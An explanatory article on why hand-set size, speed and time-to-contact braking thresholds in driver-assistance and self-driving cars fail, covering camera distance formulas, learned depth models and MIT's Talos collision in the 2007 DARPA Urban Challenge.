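# Hand-programmed braking rules in self-driving cars: why simple size and speed thresholds fail in real traffic

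## What a size-and-speed braking rule is

A size-and-speed braking rule is an instruction in a vehicle's software that applies the brakes when an object ahead is large enough and approaches fast enough. An engineer chooses both limits in advance. This is a simple kind of threshold rule, which triggers an action whenever a measured quantity passes a fixed limit. Both ordinary and self-driving cars use threshold rules. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, commonly relies on them. So does adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. The European Union has required AEB in newly registered cars since July 2024 (Betschinske and Peters, 2025, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*).

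In a few lines of pseudo-code, with numbers that serve only as illustration, the rule looks like this:

```
for each object in the lane ahead:
    if object.width >= 1.5 m and object.closing_speed >= 5 m/s:
        brake
```

Closing speed is how fast the distance between the vehicle and the object shrinks. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind a lorry doing 12 m/s closes on it at 8 m/s, so the rule triggers braking.

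Even in theory, the rule is flawed because it leaves out distance. It brakes for a car 200 m away that is closing at 10 m/s, 20 seconds before any contact, but doesn't brake for a car 8 m ahead that is closing at 4 m/s, two seconds before contact. Engineers therefore often keep the threshold but apply it to the time to contact, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. This is the number of seconds left before a collision if the closing speed stays constant. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives two seconds as the usual limit.

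### From sensor to brake

The software goes through roughly six steps before the car brakes. It takes measurements, groups them into objects, tracks the objects, classifies them, predicts where they will go, and decides whether to brake. Some systems skip a step. Programmers can set a limit by hand at any step.

The measurements come from radar, lidar and cameras. Radar sends out radio waves and gets the distance from the echo. It also measures closing speed directly, because relative motion shifts the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). According to Siemens' *AV and ADAS Sensors*, radar works in the dark and in bad weather but has difficulty with small objects. Most cars that measure the gap ahead use a 76.5 GHz radar, which Clemson University's *Automotive Electronics* lists as the usual sensor for cruise control and collision avoidance. Lidar times a pulse of laser light to an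 object and back, as the chip maker NXP explains. A camera delivers only a picture, so software has to infer distance and speed from it. The system's range and field of view are also limited. For example, the simplified emergency brake that Betschinske and Peters built for their research covers an angle of 60 degrees out to 200 m.

A lidar returns separate points, which the software has to group into objects. The Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, the manual for an open-source braking module, lists the default limits for this step. The module groups points that lie within 15 cm of each other, and counts a group as a possible obstacle only if it has at least 10 points, including at least one higher than 10 cm. It discards sparser or flatter groups, and later steps that use the same groups cannot recover them.

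A track is the system's running record of one object's position and motion over successive measurements. Tracking keeps a single noisy reading from stopping the car, but it delays braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup brake for a research vehicle that waits for two or three consecutive lidar scans before it acts, unless an object is already very close and blocks much of the path. At ten scans a second, a car moving at 30 km/h travels about 0.8 m during each extra scan. The delay can start over if the system loses track of an object. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a brake rule for a simulated car that restarts an object's track if the measured gap jumps by more than 4 m or the detector loses the object. The rule then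 requires six new sightings within a second.

Classification assigns a detected object to a category such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. An engineer can write much of this by hand. In an early example, *Real-time multiple vehicle detection and tracking from a moving vehicle* (Betke, Haritaoglu and Davis, 2000), a program searched camera images for rectangular outlines and compared them with stored pictures of vehicles. The program gave one to three credits to an outline with a ratio of sides between 0.7 and 1.4, and ten credits for a good match with a large enough stored picture. It gave penalties for poor matches, and classified the object as a car once the credits passed ten and exceeded the penalties.

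The prediction step extends the current motion of the vehicle and the object into the future. Betschinske and Peters first discard all oncoming vehicles to reduce unnecessary braking, which also excludes any possible collision with them. They then calculate five seconds ahead and check whether the two paths meet. A predicted collision must persist for more than 0.3 seconds before it reaches the final step, which applies the brakes partially when the time to contact falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds. Both thresholds follow an early commercial system from 2009.

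The decision can also compare distances. For a stationary obstacle, the Autoware module brakes when the gap is smaller than

*d = v·t + v²/(2a) + m*

where *v* is the vehicle's speed, *t* a response time (1 second by default), *a* the assumed deceleration (3 m/s²) and *m* a margin (2 m). At 10 m/s this gives about 29 m. But the module's predicted path reaches only 1.5 seconds ahead by default, which is 15 m at that speed. An obstacle 25 m away is therefore within the braking distance and still triggers nothing, because it does not yet count as being in the path. Limits at different steps interact, and reading the last one alone can mislead.

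### What the rule takes for granted

An engineer who writes the toy rule makes assumptions about the road that are not stated in the code. One is that an object's size is enough to identify it. A motorcycle is narrower than 1.5 m, so the rule never brakes for it, while a large sign at the edge of a bend may pass the test. Another is that the sensor sees cars from behind. Betke and colleagues stored pictures of vehicle rears, which are roughly as wide as they are tall. A car standing across the road is about three times as long as it is tall, which is far outside the range of 0.7 to 1.4.

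A car approaches every stationary object ahead at the car's own speed, so closing speed can't distinguish a bridge support from a stalled car. An engineer who wants the rule to ignore roadside objects needs another condition. A simple one is to require that the object be moving over the ground, but this assumes that stationary objects aren't dangerous.

Slope, light and grip also affect braking rules. Hiratsuka and colleagues estimate distance by projecting the bottom edge of an object's outline in the picture onto flat ground, so a slope can distort the estimate. Cameras also depend on light. Betke and colleagues found that recognising a car from one or two images worked reliably only with enough contrast between the vehicle and the background. A car also needs more room to stop on ice. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* describes one remedy,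 a time limit that grows as the road gets more slippery.

### Missed braking and false braking

A braking rule can produce missed braking, where the system doesn't brake when a collision is coming (a false negative), or false braking, often called phantom braking, where it brakes when nothing is in the way (a false positive). False braking can cause an accident if the driver behind reacts too late, and it makes the driver of the braking car trust the system less.

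Some braking is neither clearly necessary nor clearly unnecessary, such as braking hard for a car that was about to turn off anyway. Betschinske and Peters found three standards in use for deciding when braking is necessary: the driver's expectation, some measure of danger, and whether a collision would otherwise have happened. People who label recorded events by hand can therefore disagree about the same event, so a reported rate of false braking may depend on who did the labeling.

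Changing a single limit usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Hiratsuka and colleagues measured this on recordings of 150 simulated drives without an emergency brake, of which 41 ended in a frontal collision and 62 had no incident. Their rule reacts to objects inside a strip along the planned path. They replayed the recordings with the strip reaching 1.3 m to each side, then 1.6 m, and changed nothing else.

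| Strip, each side of path | Collisions where the rule braked at least 0.5 s before impact | Collisions it missed | Incident-free drives with false braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 32 of 41 | 9 | 19 of 62 |
| 1.6 m | 36 of 41 | 5 | 22 of 62 |

Many of the false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb, whose outlines in the picture reached past their wheels into the strip. The team chose the narrow strip. In later simulated drives with the brake active, 12 at-fault collisions remained. In six of them, the obstacle was about 2 m to the side and entered the strip too late or not at all.

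Better measurement can reduce false braking without missing more collisions. An earlier version of the rule caught 38 of the 41 collisions but braked falsely in 38 of the 62 incident-free drives. After the team trimmed the outlines slightly, narrowed the strip somewhat and required more sightings of each object, the rule still caught 38 collisions and braked falsely in 24 drives, though some warnings came later. Even 24 in 62 would be intolerable on a public road. The competition for which the team built the rule did not treat being hit from behind as the car's fault, so its scoring favoured caution.

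### Design conditions and brittleness

Design conditions are the roads, speeds, weather, light and kinds of object for which engineers built and tested a system. The industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition, under which the domain can include restrictions on place, time of day and traffic.

A system is brittle if it performs well within its design conditions and fails abruptly outside them. Woods describes this as a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge a system's boundaries, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*. *Brittle System Analysis* borrows from materials science and measures brittleness as the ratio of performance within tolerance to performance outside it. A system that gets only slightly worse beyond its limits has a low ratio.

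Pan and colleagues simulated a car driving at up to 30 km/h towards a post at the outer edge of its path, on a straight road and on bends with radii from 6 to 26 m. One version of the brake checked a simple four-sided area ahead of the car. It detected the post in every trial, but the car still hit the post in 36.1% of them, because on tight bends the post entered the area too late for the car to stop. The same area was acceptable on straight roads and wide bends. A version that checked the full area swept by the car's body around the bend avoided every collision.

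The same limits can trigger braking rarely on one kind of road and often on another. Betschinske and Peters ran their brake over drone recordings of real traffic. It never triggered in about 36,000 km of motorway driving, but in 602 km at intersections it produced 169 braking events that they could evaluate. The counts don't measure how many of these events were false, but an engineer who tested only on the motorway recordings would have seen none of them.

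### Limits set by hand and parameters fitted to examples

A hand-set limit is a number that a person chose and can explain. A computer sets fitted parameters by adjusting a large number of them together until the program's output matches labelled examples. A learned detector uses these parameters to find objects, and normally no single parameter represents a condition such as "at least 1.5 m wide".

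Both groups used data to choose their numbers. Betke and colleagues conceded that their credits looked "somewhat ad hoc" but had chosen them after careful experiments, and Hiratsuka and colleagues set the width of their strip by replaying recordings. A person can still read each number, and each has a single meaning.

Most real vehicles combine learned models with hand-written rules. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' system, one learned model plans the route and another detects objects in the camera picture. Hand-written code then keeps only detections that have confidence scores above 0.5 and belong to one of seven types: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train or truck. The emergency brake therefore has no rule for a fallen tree, even one that is clearly visible in the picture.

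A system whose parameters are fitted to examples can still be brittle. In *Rethinking the maturity of artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings*, Cummings described the learned vision systems of the late 2010s as brittle, which could fail to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side or lane markings partly covered by snow.

### Why engineers choose simple rules

Simple rules run fast on inexpensive hardware. Pan and colleagues designed their backup brake for microcontrollers and a single lidar. The rules are also predictable, since the same measurements always lead to the same decision. A reviewer can check them line by line, which nobody can do with the millions of fitted parameters in a learned model. For this reason, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes running a rule-based perception path beside the learned one, with a switch between the two.

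Engineers can sometimes prove what a simple rule will detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a lidar method that is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx + b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. The minimum height therefore increases with distance. Engineers can use this bound to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time, provided the method's stated conditions hold. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle is present. In the earlier design, the safety layer could respond only with a full stop, which made the car overcautious even when its learned perception was working correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* aims to reduce this overcaution.

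A crude braking rule can still help a learned driver avoid many at-fault collisions. When Hiratsuka and colleagues switched on their emergency brake in 150 simulated scenes, the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11. They had tuned the brake's limits on those same scenes, so the gain may be smaller in others. In the first set of runs, the number of scenes where another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25.

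## A camera that judges danger from a car's width in the picture

Around 2000, programs that looked for cars in camera pictures mostly searched for edges, lines where the brightness changes sharply. On the rear of a car, the roof, window, bumper and the shadow underneath form horizontal edges, and the sides form two vertical ones. In 2004 the Israeli company Mobileye presented a collision warning system that depended on finding such outlines. It used one inexpensive camera and no radar or lidar, and judged the danger from how fast the car ahead grew in the picture.

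### Finding the car

The program by Betke and colleagues quickly searched every tenth picture for long, unbroken edges, then examined the area around each find more closely. It added up the horizontal edges along each row of pixels and the vertical edges along each column. The outermost rows and columns with totals above half of the largest total became the four sides of a possible car. The program checked the area's proportions and compared its left and right halves, since the rear of a car is nearly symmetrical. It also looked for a matching pair of bright red rear lights, which helped at night and in tunnels. Once it had recognised a car, it copied the car's image and searched for a match in later pictures.

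On recordings from German and American highways, the program found and followed 48 of 56 cars and raised six false alarms. It worked in snow, and in darkness if the background was plain. On city expressways at night, background lights made outlines hard to find, and dense traffic made this worse. The program still usually found the car directly in front. When the sides of a car were about as bright as the background, the program could place the left and right edges at the same spot.

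Some programmers took their limits from examples. In *Robust car tracking using Kalman filtering and Bayesian templates*, Dellaert and Thorpe treated a car as a rectangle with strong edges on all sides, and marked the cars in 100 pictures by hand. Their program used these examples to estimate how likely a given row or column was to contain the edge of a car. It then searched for the best rectangle among the few most likely candidates for each side.

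Later systems mixed the two approaches. *Perception advances in outdoor vehicle detection for automatic cruise control* (Álvarez, Sotelo and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that selected areas of the picture by their horizontal edges, their symmetry and a width close to that of an "ideal car". A classifier trained on thousands of examples then decided which of these areas were vehicles. An object that failed the hand-written checks never reached the classifier, even if the classifier could have recognized it.

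### Width, distance and a fixed trigger

An object's image shrinks in proportion to its distance. Light from the two sides of a vehicle crosses in the lens and forms two triangles of the same shape, one in front of the camera and one inside it. A vehicle that is *W* metres wide and *Z* metres away therefore has an image

*w = fW/Z*

pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. A camera with 640 pixels across a 47-degree view has a focal length of 320/tan(23.5°), or about 736 pixels. In its picture, a car 1.8 m wide and 50 m away is 26.5 pixels wide.

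The simplest rule for such a camera would be to brake when the image of the vehicle ahead reaches a fixed width. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 45 m to stop. An engineer thinking of ordinary cars might therefore set the limit at 26.5 pixels, which leaves 5 m to spare. The table shows the results for a stationary vehicle ahead, assuming the brakes respond instantly.

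| Vehicle ahead | True width | Distance when its image reaches 26.5 pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 2.5 m | 69 m | Car stops about 25 m short |
| Car | 1.8 m | 50 m | Car stops about 5 m short |
| Motorcycle | 0.8 m | 22 m | Car hits it at about 64 km/h |

Even for the ordinary car, a delay of 0.2 seconds at 25 m/s uses up the margin. The rule also doesn't account for closing speed. It would trigger braking for a lorry that stays 60 m ahead, since the lorry's image is about 31 pixels wide.

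An engineer can instead rearrange the formula to calculate the distance from an assumed width, as Betke and colleagues did with the width of a typical car. Park and Hwang (2014), in *Robust Range Estimation with a Monocular Camera for Vision-Based Forward Collision Warning*, give vehicle widths of 1.4 to 2.6 m. If the program assumes 1.82 m for every vehicle, the distance can be wrong by 30%. At 50 m, a vehicle 2.6 m wide seems to be 35 m away, and one 1.4 m wide seems to be 65 m away. The error for the narrow vehicle is more dangerous because it makes the program react too late.

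### Time to contact from the growth of the image

The method that Dagan, Mano and colleagues (2004), in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, used at Mobileye needs no assumed width. It compares two pictures of the same vehicle, taken a short time Δ*t* apart. If the vehicle is at distance *Z*₁ in the first and *Z*₂ in the second, its image widths are *fW/Z*₁ and *fW/Z*₂. Dividing the second width by the first gives the ratio

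*S = Z₁/Z₂*

in which both the focal length and the true width have cancelled out. At a constant closing speed *v*, the first distance was larger than the second by *v*Δ*t*, so *S* = 1 + *v*Δ*t*/*Z*₂. The time to contact *T* is *Z*₂/*v*. Substituting it gives *S* − 1 = Δ*t*/*T*, and therefore

*T = Δt/(S − 1)*

The idea is older than the Mobileye system. *Binary TTC* (2021) dates some methods of estimating time to contact to the 1990s.

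Suppose the 1.8 m car is 52.5 m away in the first picture and 50 m away 0.1 seconds later, so the gap is closing at 25 m/s. The car's image grows from 25.2 to 26.5 pixels wide, so *S* is 1.05 and *T* is 0.1/0.05, or 2 seconds. A lorry or a motorcycle at the same distance and closing speed would also grow by 5% in the picture, so a two-second limit triggers at 50 m for all three.

The program still has to find the vehicle's edges. It doesn't matter much which edges it uses, because the rear window grows by the same percentage as the whole car, but it has to use the same ones in both pictures. Betke and colleagues found that their program sometimes mistook the rear window for the whole rear of a car, and they added a step that widened the outline when this happened. If an outline jumps from a window 1.4 m wide to a body 1.8 m wide within 0.1 seconds, *S* is 1.29 and the formula gives a time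 to contact of 0.35 seconds, even if the gap between the cars is constant. If the program finds no outline, it has nothing to compare and gives no warning.

Small measurement errors also affect the result. The car's image grew by only 1.3 pixels between the two pictures. If the program overestimates that growth by half a pixel, *T* comes out at about 1.4 seconds, and if it underestimates it by half a pixel, at about 3.3 seconds. With a two-second limit, the first error can cause a false alarm slightly earlier in the approach, and the second delays a necessary warning. A motorcycle at the same distance grows by less than 0.6 pixels, so a half-pixel error can hide nearly all of that growth. Although the formula doesn't use a vehicle's true width, the width still affects how accurately the program can measure.

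Horn and Fang give a similar example in *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface*. When contact is 100 pictures away, an image 100 pixels wide grows by one pixel per picture. To estimate the time to contact to within 10%, the program has to measure the width to a tenth of a pixel.

One remedy is to leave more time between the two pictures. Over half a second, the image of the car in the example grows by 5.3 pixels, and a half-pixel error then gives a time to contact between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds. But the formula assumes a constant closing speed, and over a longer interval one of the vehicles is more likely to brake or accelerate. Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, had studied these limits on accuracy a year before the warning system. Álvarez and colleagues restate their result for the interval that gives the smallest error in closing speed as

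*Δt = √(2Z²e/(fWa))*

where *e* is the measuring error in pixels and *a* the acceleration of the car with the camera. At 50 m, with a half-pixel error and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the best interval is about one second. For a car at constant speed the formula gives an infinite interval, so Álvarez and colleagues capped it at 1.8 seconds.

Horn and Fang tried to do without edges by calculating the time to contact from changes in brightness across a whole region of the picture, so their method doesn't have to find or follow an object. On artificial picture sequences, its estimates were too long by up to 20% when contact was far off and by less than 10% when it was near. An estimate that is too long delays the warning. In sequences with a toy car, the errors were again largest at a distance, perhaps because unchanging background then filled much of the picture. Locating the vehicle therefore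 still helps a program that uses whole regions.

### The Mobileye warning

A vehicle's growing image doesn't by itself show that a collision is coming, since the image of a vehicle in the next lane also grows as the car approaches it. Dagan and colleagues therefore used the vehicle's position in the picture as well as its size. On a straight road, the image of an object in the car's path spreads to both sides of the point the car is heading towards, while the image of an object the car will pass slides towards the edge of the picture. The program could measure size and position from the picture without building a three-dimensional model of the scene.

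The team drove the system on highways and tested its collision avoidance on test tracks. The estimate is less accurate when contact is further off. At a given closing speed, a car four seconds away appears half as wide in the image as a car two seconds away, and its width grows at half the percentage rate. The same error in pixels therefore causes roughly four times the relative error in the estimate. A system that only has to decide whether two seconds remain can tolerate poor estimates at six seconds, as long as they don't fall below two.

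The system leaves the braking to the driver, and two seconds is a short time to react and stop at motorway speed. But a warning too late to prevent a crash can still reduce its severity, and small gains in time may prevent many crashes. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application that Mobileye filed in 2006, cites a 1992 Daimler-Benz study of rear-end collisions. According to the application, an extra half second of warning would let drivers prevent about 60% of these collisions, and an extra second about 90%.

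Dagan and colleagues designed the system for rear-end collisions on highways, in which the camera sees the other vehicle from behind. The formula for *T* would work equally well for the side of a lorry, but only if the software recognised it as a vehicle. In 2016 a Tesla with a later Mobileye chip did not brake for a lorry crossing its path.

### Distance from the point where a car meets the road

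Adaptive cruise control has to keep a gap, so it needs the distance in metres as well as the time to contact. When two cars drive at the same speed, *S* is 1 and the time to contact is infinite, even if they are only 5 m apart.

In 2003, Stein and colleagues obtained this distance from the place where the vehicle ahead meets the road. On a flat road, this point appears closer to the horizon the farther away the vehicle is. If the camera is *H* metres above the road and the point is *y* pixels below the horizon, the distance is

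*Z = fH/y*

The method does not require an assumption about the vehicle's width. With the 736-pixel lens at a height of 1.2 m, a car touches the road 17.7 pixels below the horizon at 50 m and 8.8 pixels below it at 100 m, so the road between those distances takes up fewer than nine rows of pixels.

An error of *n* pixels in the contact point changes the estimated distance by roughly *nZ*²/(*fH*), so doubling the distance quadruples the error in metres. For a similar camera, Álvarez and colleagues calculated that a one-pixel error changes the estimate by 5% at 44 m and 10% at about 90 m. They considered this accurate enough for cruise control, where an error of a few metres at long range matters little. Stein and colleagues drove their system on highways for thousands of miles.

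The error grows much larger when the program has the horizon in the wrong place. A car dips at the front when it brakes, which tilts the camera down and moves everything in the picture up. If the camera tilts down by half a degree and the program keeps using the old horizon, a car 50 m away seems to be 79 m away. If it tilts up by half a degree, the same car seems to be 37 m away. Overestimating the distance is more dangerous, and it can happen just when the driver has started braking for something.

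Hills have a similar effect. A car on a rising stretch of road appears higher in the picture than it would on flat ground, so it seems farther away than it is. A car just beyond the top of a hill appears lower, so it seems closer than it is. If the car ahead stands above the assumed horizon, the formula gives no usable distance. In Park and Hwang's recordings, the true horizon moved within a band of 12 pixels on a test track and 66 pixels in a town with a hill.

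*Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* notes that a program can use lane markings to correct the horizon. Park and Hwang object that this fails when traffic hides the markings or the slope keeps changing, because the markings near the car don't show how the road runs farther ahead. They estimated the horizon from the other vehicles instead. They assumed each vehicle was 1.82 m wide, calculated its distance from that width, and used the distance to work out where the horizon should be. With several vehicles in view, the errors from wide and narrow ones partly cancel out. The estimated horizon was off by an average of 1.4 to 3.4 pixels on the test track and 6 pixels in town. With only one vehicle in view, the method amounts to guessing that vehicle's width, and the error can again reach 30%.

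Mobileye's 2007 patent application combines width and road contact in another way. The program averages its measurements of a car's true width, which stays the same, because averaging the changing distance would mix old values with new ones. It calculates the width in metres for each picture as *wH/y* and averages the results with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. It then puts the averaged width into *Z = fW/w* to get the distance. As a result, a bump in the road that distorts one width measurement has much less effect on the distance. For pedestrians, whose width changes as they turn, the program uses height.

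This method still depends on finding the bottom of the car. By day, the program looks for the dark patch under the car, and at night for the strip of road lit by that car's own headlights. If shadows or other marks spoil more than half of the pixel columns in the area, the program discards the picture. Averaging reduces random errors, but a long slope would shift the contact point in the same direction in every picture, and so shift the average too. The patent application therefore adds several ways to correct the horizon, including tracking how points on the road move and measuring the car's tilt with a sensor.

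### How current camera systems estimate distance

Many driver-assistance systems still rely on a single camera. Mobileye says one windscreen camera can support both automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. But learned models now do much of the distance estimation. NVIDIA's *To Go the Distance, We Built Systems That Could Better Perceive It* describes the flat-road method as common before deep neural networks and notes that it fails on hills. NVIDIA's system uses a neural network to estimate the distance to objects from one camera. Developers now train the largest distance-estimation models on tens of millions of images, according to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026).

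These models are subject to the same ambiguity as the pixel trigger, because a nearby object seen through a short lens can look identical to a distant one seen through a long lens. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted an image as a failure if the model's distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of the pixels. The best model failed on 7.7% of the images. In 78.8% of all failures, the model had the shape of the scene right and only its overall scale wrong, which is the same error an engineer makes by assuming the wrong width for a vehicle. Results on roads can be much better. One model that was given the camera's focal length failed on only 0.3% of the images in KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car.

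Learned models may use the same cues as the older formulas. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which van Dijk and de Croon altered pictures and found that one network relied mainly on an object's vertical position in the picture, and less on its apparent size. Such a network is likely to be sensitive to camera height, as the road-contact method is.

Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, measured this sensitivity in simulation. They took a detector trained on pictures from the height of a passenger car and raised the camera by 0.76 m. The detector's accuracy score fell from 76% to 41%, mostly because its distance estimates were wrong. With the higher camera, the learned distances were on average too short, whereas distances from the road-contact formula, which dates from the early 2000s, were too long. Because these errors were in opposite directions, averaging the two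 estimates inside the model made it more than 45% better at handling new camera heights.

Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, compared several models' distance estimates with lidar measurements that reached beyond 400 m. The models systematically underestimated long distances, starting at 75 to 125 m. The team attributes this to training data in which most lidar measurements come from nearby objects. Underestimating distance makes a car brake too early, which is less dangerous than braking too late but can contribute to false braking.

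Some researchers train models to estimate time to contact directly. *Binary TTC* classifies each pixel by whether the point it shows will reach the camera within a chosen time, such as the two-second limit. *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (2026) adds an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. Its learned estimates of time to contact had much smaller errors than those of earlier methods that did not use learning.

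Learning can also make a system less dependent on recognising a vehicle first. In *End-to-End Monocular Range Estimation for Forward Collision Warning*, Tang and Li (2020) argue that systems which detect an object and then measure its distance work only for the categories in their training data. They trained a network to estimate the distance to the closest object ahead, and designed it to work even for kinds of object it had not seen in training.

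None of this gives an engineer a guaranteed limit on the error. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) treats the lack of such a limit as a fundamental obstacle to certifying learned distance estimates for safety. It instead applies *w = fW/Z* to the lettering on a number plate, which has a known, standardised size. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) also calculates distance from the height of the characters, and uses learned models only to read the plate. This avoids having to guess the vehicle's width, but it works only when the camera can see a legible plate.

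## The robot that ignored slow cars: MIT's Talos in 2007

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a driverless car, Talos, that picked out other vehicles first by their size and later by their speed. They entered it in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race that the US Defense Department's research agency held on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a closed air base in California. Eleven driverless vehicles each had to cover about 60 miles (97 km) within six hours while obeying California traffic law and sharing the course with human-driven cars.

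Talos finished fourth, but it collided at low speed with two other robots, including Cornell University's Skynet. MIT and Cornell compared the logs of both cars, and Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) published the result in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*.

### From the size of a car to its speed

Talos was a Land Rover with 15 radars, five cameras and 13 lidars. The most important lidar was on the roof and swept 64 laser beams around the car 15 times a second. In April 2007 the team still planned to "detect and track cars and other obstacles" (Leonard, Barrett and colleagues, 2007, *Team MIT Urban Challenge Technical Report*). The first version of the software counted any object roughly the size of a car as a car. This produced many false detections in cluttered streets, because a piece of wall or a hedge can be as long as a car.

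Until June 2007, Talos's software classified vehicles by their size and their closeness to a lane. During one test, sensor noise made it briefly lose track of a vehicle at a junction where vehicles go in order of arrival. When the vehicle reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos drove off before its turn.

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a narrower fix in Boss, the car from Carnegie Mellon University and its partners that won the race. Boss's software also lost track of vehicles and renumbered them, so the team worked out the order of arrival from the entrances to the junction instead of trying to follow individual vehicles through it.

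The MIT team instead stopped classifying objects as vehicles altogether. Any classification is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the software had relied on it blindly. The new version only distinguished moving objects from static ones:

```
for each object:
    if object.speed >= 3.0 m/s:
        moving: stay out of the space ahead of it
    else:
        static: stay clear of where it is now
```

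The speed here is the object's speed over the ground, and 3.0 m/s is about 11 km/h. The software marked an area in front of each moving object as off-limits, with a longer area for faster objects. On a road, the area followed the lane. At a junction, it also extended towards the exit the object seemed to be heading for. The software made no predictions for static objects.

Unlike the toy rule, this one affected braking only indirectly. Talos still steered around slow objects, but it planned its path as if they would stay where they were.

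### Why the limit was so high

A lidar measures where things are, so the software has to calculate speed from changes in position. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard, How and colleagues, 2008) explains how Talos did this. Fifteen times a second, the software grouped lidar points into chunks no more than 35 cm across and joined chunks within 25 cm of each other into one object. It then matched each object with the earlier object that shared the most chunks with it, and calculated a speed from the difference between the boxes that enclosed the two. It averaged this speed with earlier values.

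At 15 measurements a second, a shift of 20 cm between two measurements looks like a speed of 0.2 × 15 = 3 m/s.

A stationary wall can appear to shift by that much. As Talos drives past a corner, more of the wall behind the corner comes into view. Fletcher and colleagues explain that the new points join the object and move its centre, so the object seems to have moved. If 40 cm of additional wall appears at one end, the centre shifts by 20 cm. This can easily happen at 6 m/s, when Talos covers 40 cm between measurements. If the corner is half as far to Talos's side as the wall is, each measurement reveals another 40 cm of wall.

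The effect is stronger when Talos sees a wall through a narrow gap. Only a small patch of the wall is visible, and the patch slides along the wall as Talos drives. If the wall runs parallel to the road, the patch appears to move backwards at

*u = v(D − d)/d*

where *v* is Talos's speed, *d* the sideways distance to the gap and *D* the sideways distance to the wall. With the gap 5 m away and the wall 10 m away, *u* equals *v*. At 6 m/s Talos would therefore detect something like an oncoming vehicle doing 6 m/s, twice the limit. In one of the team's examples, a building seen past a nearby obstacle gave the same lidar readings as a fast-approaching car. The 3.0 m/s limit made such phantoms rarer but could not remove them.

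Other teams had tried to calculate which surfaces a nearer object would hide, but this became difficult with 64 beams at different angles and obstacles of different heights.

Observing slow vehicles for longer would have made their speed easier to measure. A car moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in a second, far more than a single false jump of 20 cm. But the team wanted speed estimates with as little delay as possible, because fast vehicles were the most urgent danger. Leonard and colleagues found that the system could reliably track objects moving faster than 3 m/s, but that noise easily obscured lower speeds.

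Talos's radars didn't fill this gap, because they measured speed only to within a few metres per second and the team used them to find fast vehicles beyond the lidars' range.

The rule also depended on the race being designed without pedestrians. People walk at about 1.4 m/s, so Talos would have treated someone crossing the road as a static object.

### The collision

About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet and Talos approached a junction where both had to turn onto a one-way circuit. Skynet was in front, followed by its chase car and then Talos. A DARPA driver in the chase car could pause Skynet by radio. Skynet drove into the junction, stopped, reversed almost to the stop line, moved forward and stopped again.

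Talos should have waited behind the chase car. But a bug in the software that drew the lanes made the road seem 3 m wider on the left than it was, so Talos found room to pass. While it was beside the chase car, Skynet reversed onto the spot Talos was heading for, and Talos stopped. After Skynet moved forward, Talos drove up to the stop line. It checked for traffic from the left, found none, and set off around Skynet's left side.

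On ordinary stretches of road, the software kept a buffer in front of and behind obstacles. It omitted the buffer at junctions because the team had assumed that obstacles there would be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees. Talos therefore planned a path through the gap between Skynet and the left edge of the lane. It then had to turn right to enter the exit lane at a shallow angle, which took it close across the front of Skynet.

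Skynet began to move forward as Talos was passing. It reached about 1.5 m/s, or 10 cm per measurement. This was half the limit, so Talos continued to treat Skynet as a group of static objects.

| Time | Talos | Skynet |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 s before contact | Passing Skynet on the left | Starts tracking Talos as a moving object |
| 0.55 s before | Travelling at about 2 m/s, finds that its planned path is no longer safe | Keeps moving forward |
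| About 0.5 s before | Looks for a new path | Loses track of Talos, which is now too close to measure, and assumes that it continues as before |
| 0.4 s before | Coasts, and DARPA pauses it by radio | Keeps moving forward |
| Contact | Still moving at 1.5 m/s | Has changed neither speed nor direction |
| 0.75 s after | At rest, pushed about 0.3 m by the impact | Comes to a stop at about the same time |

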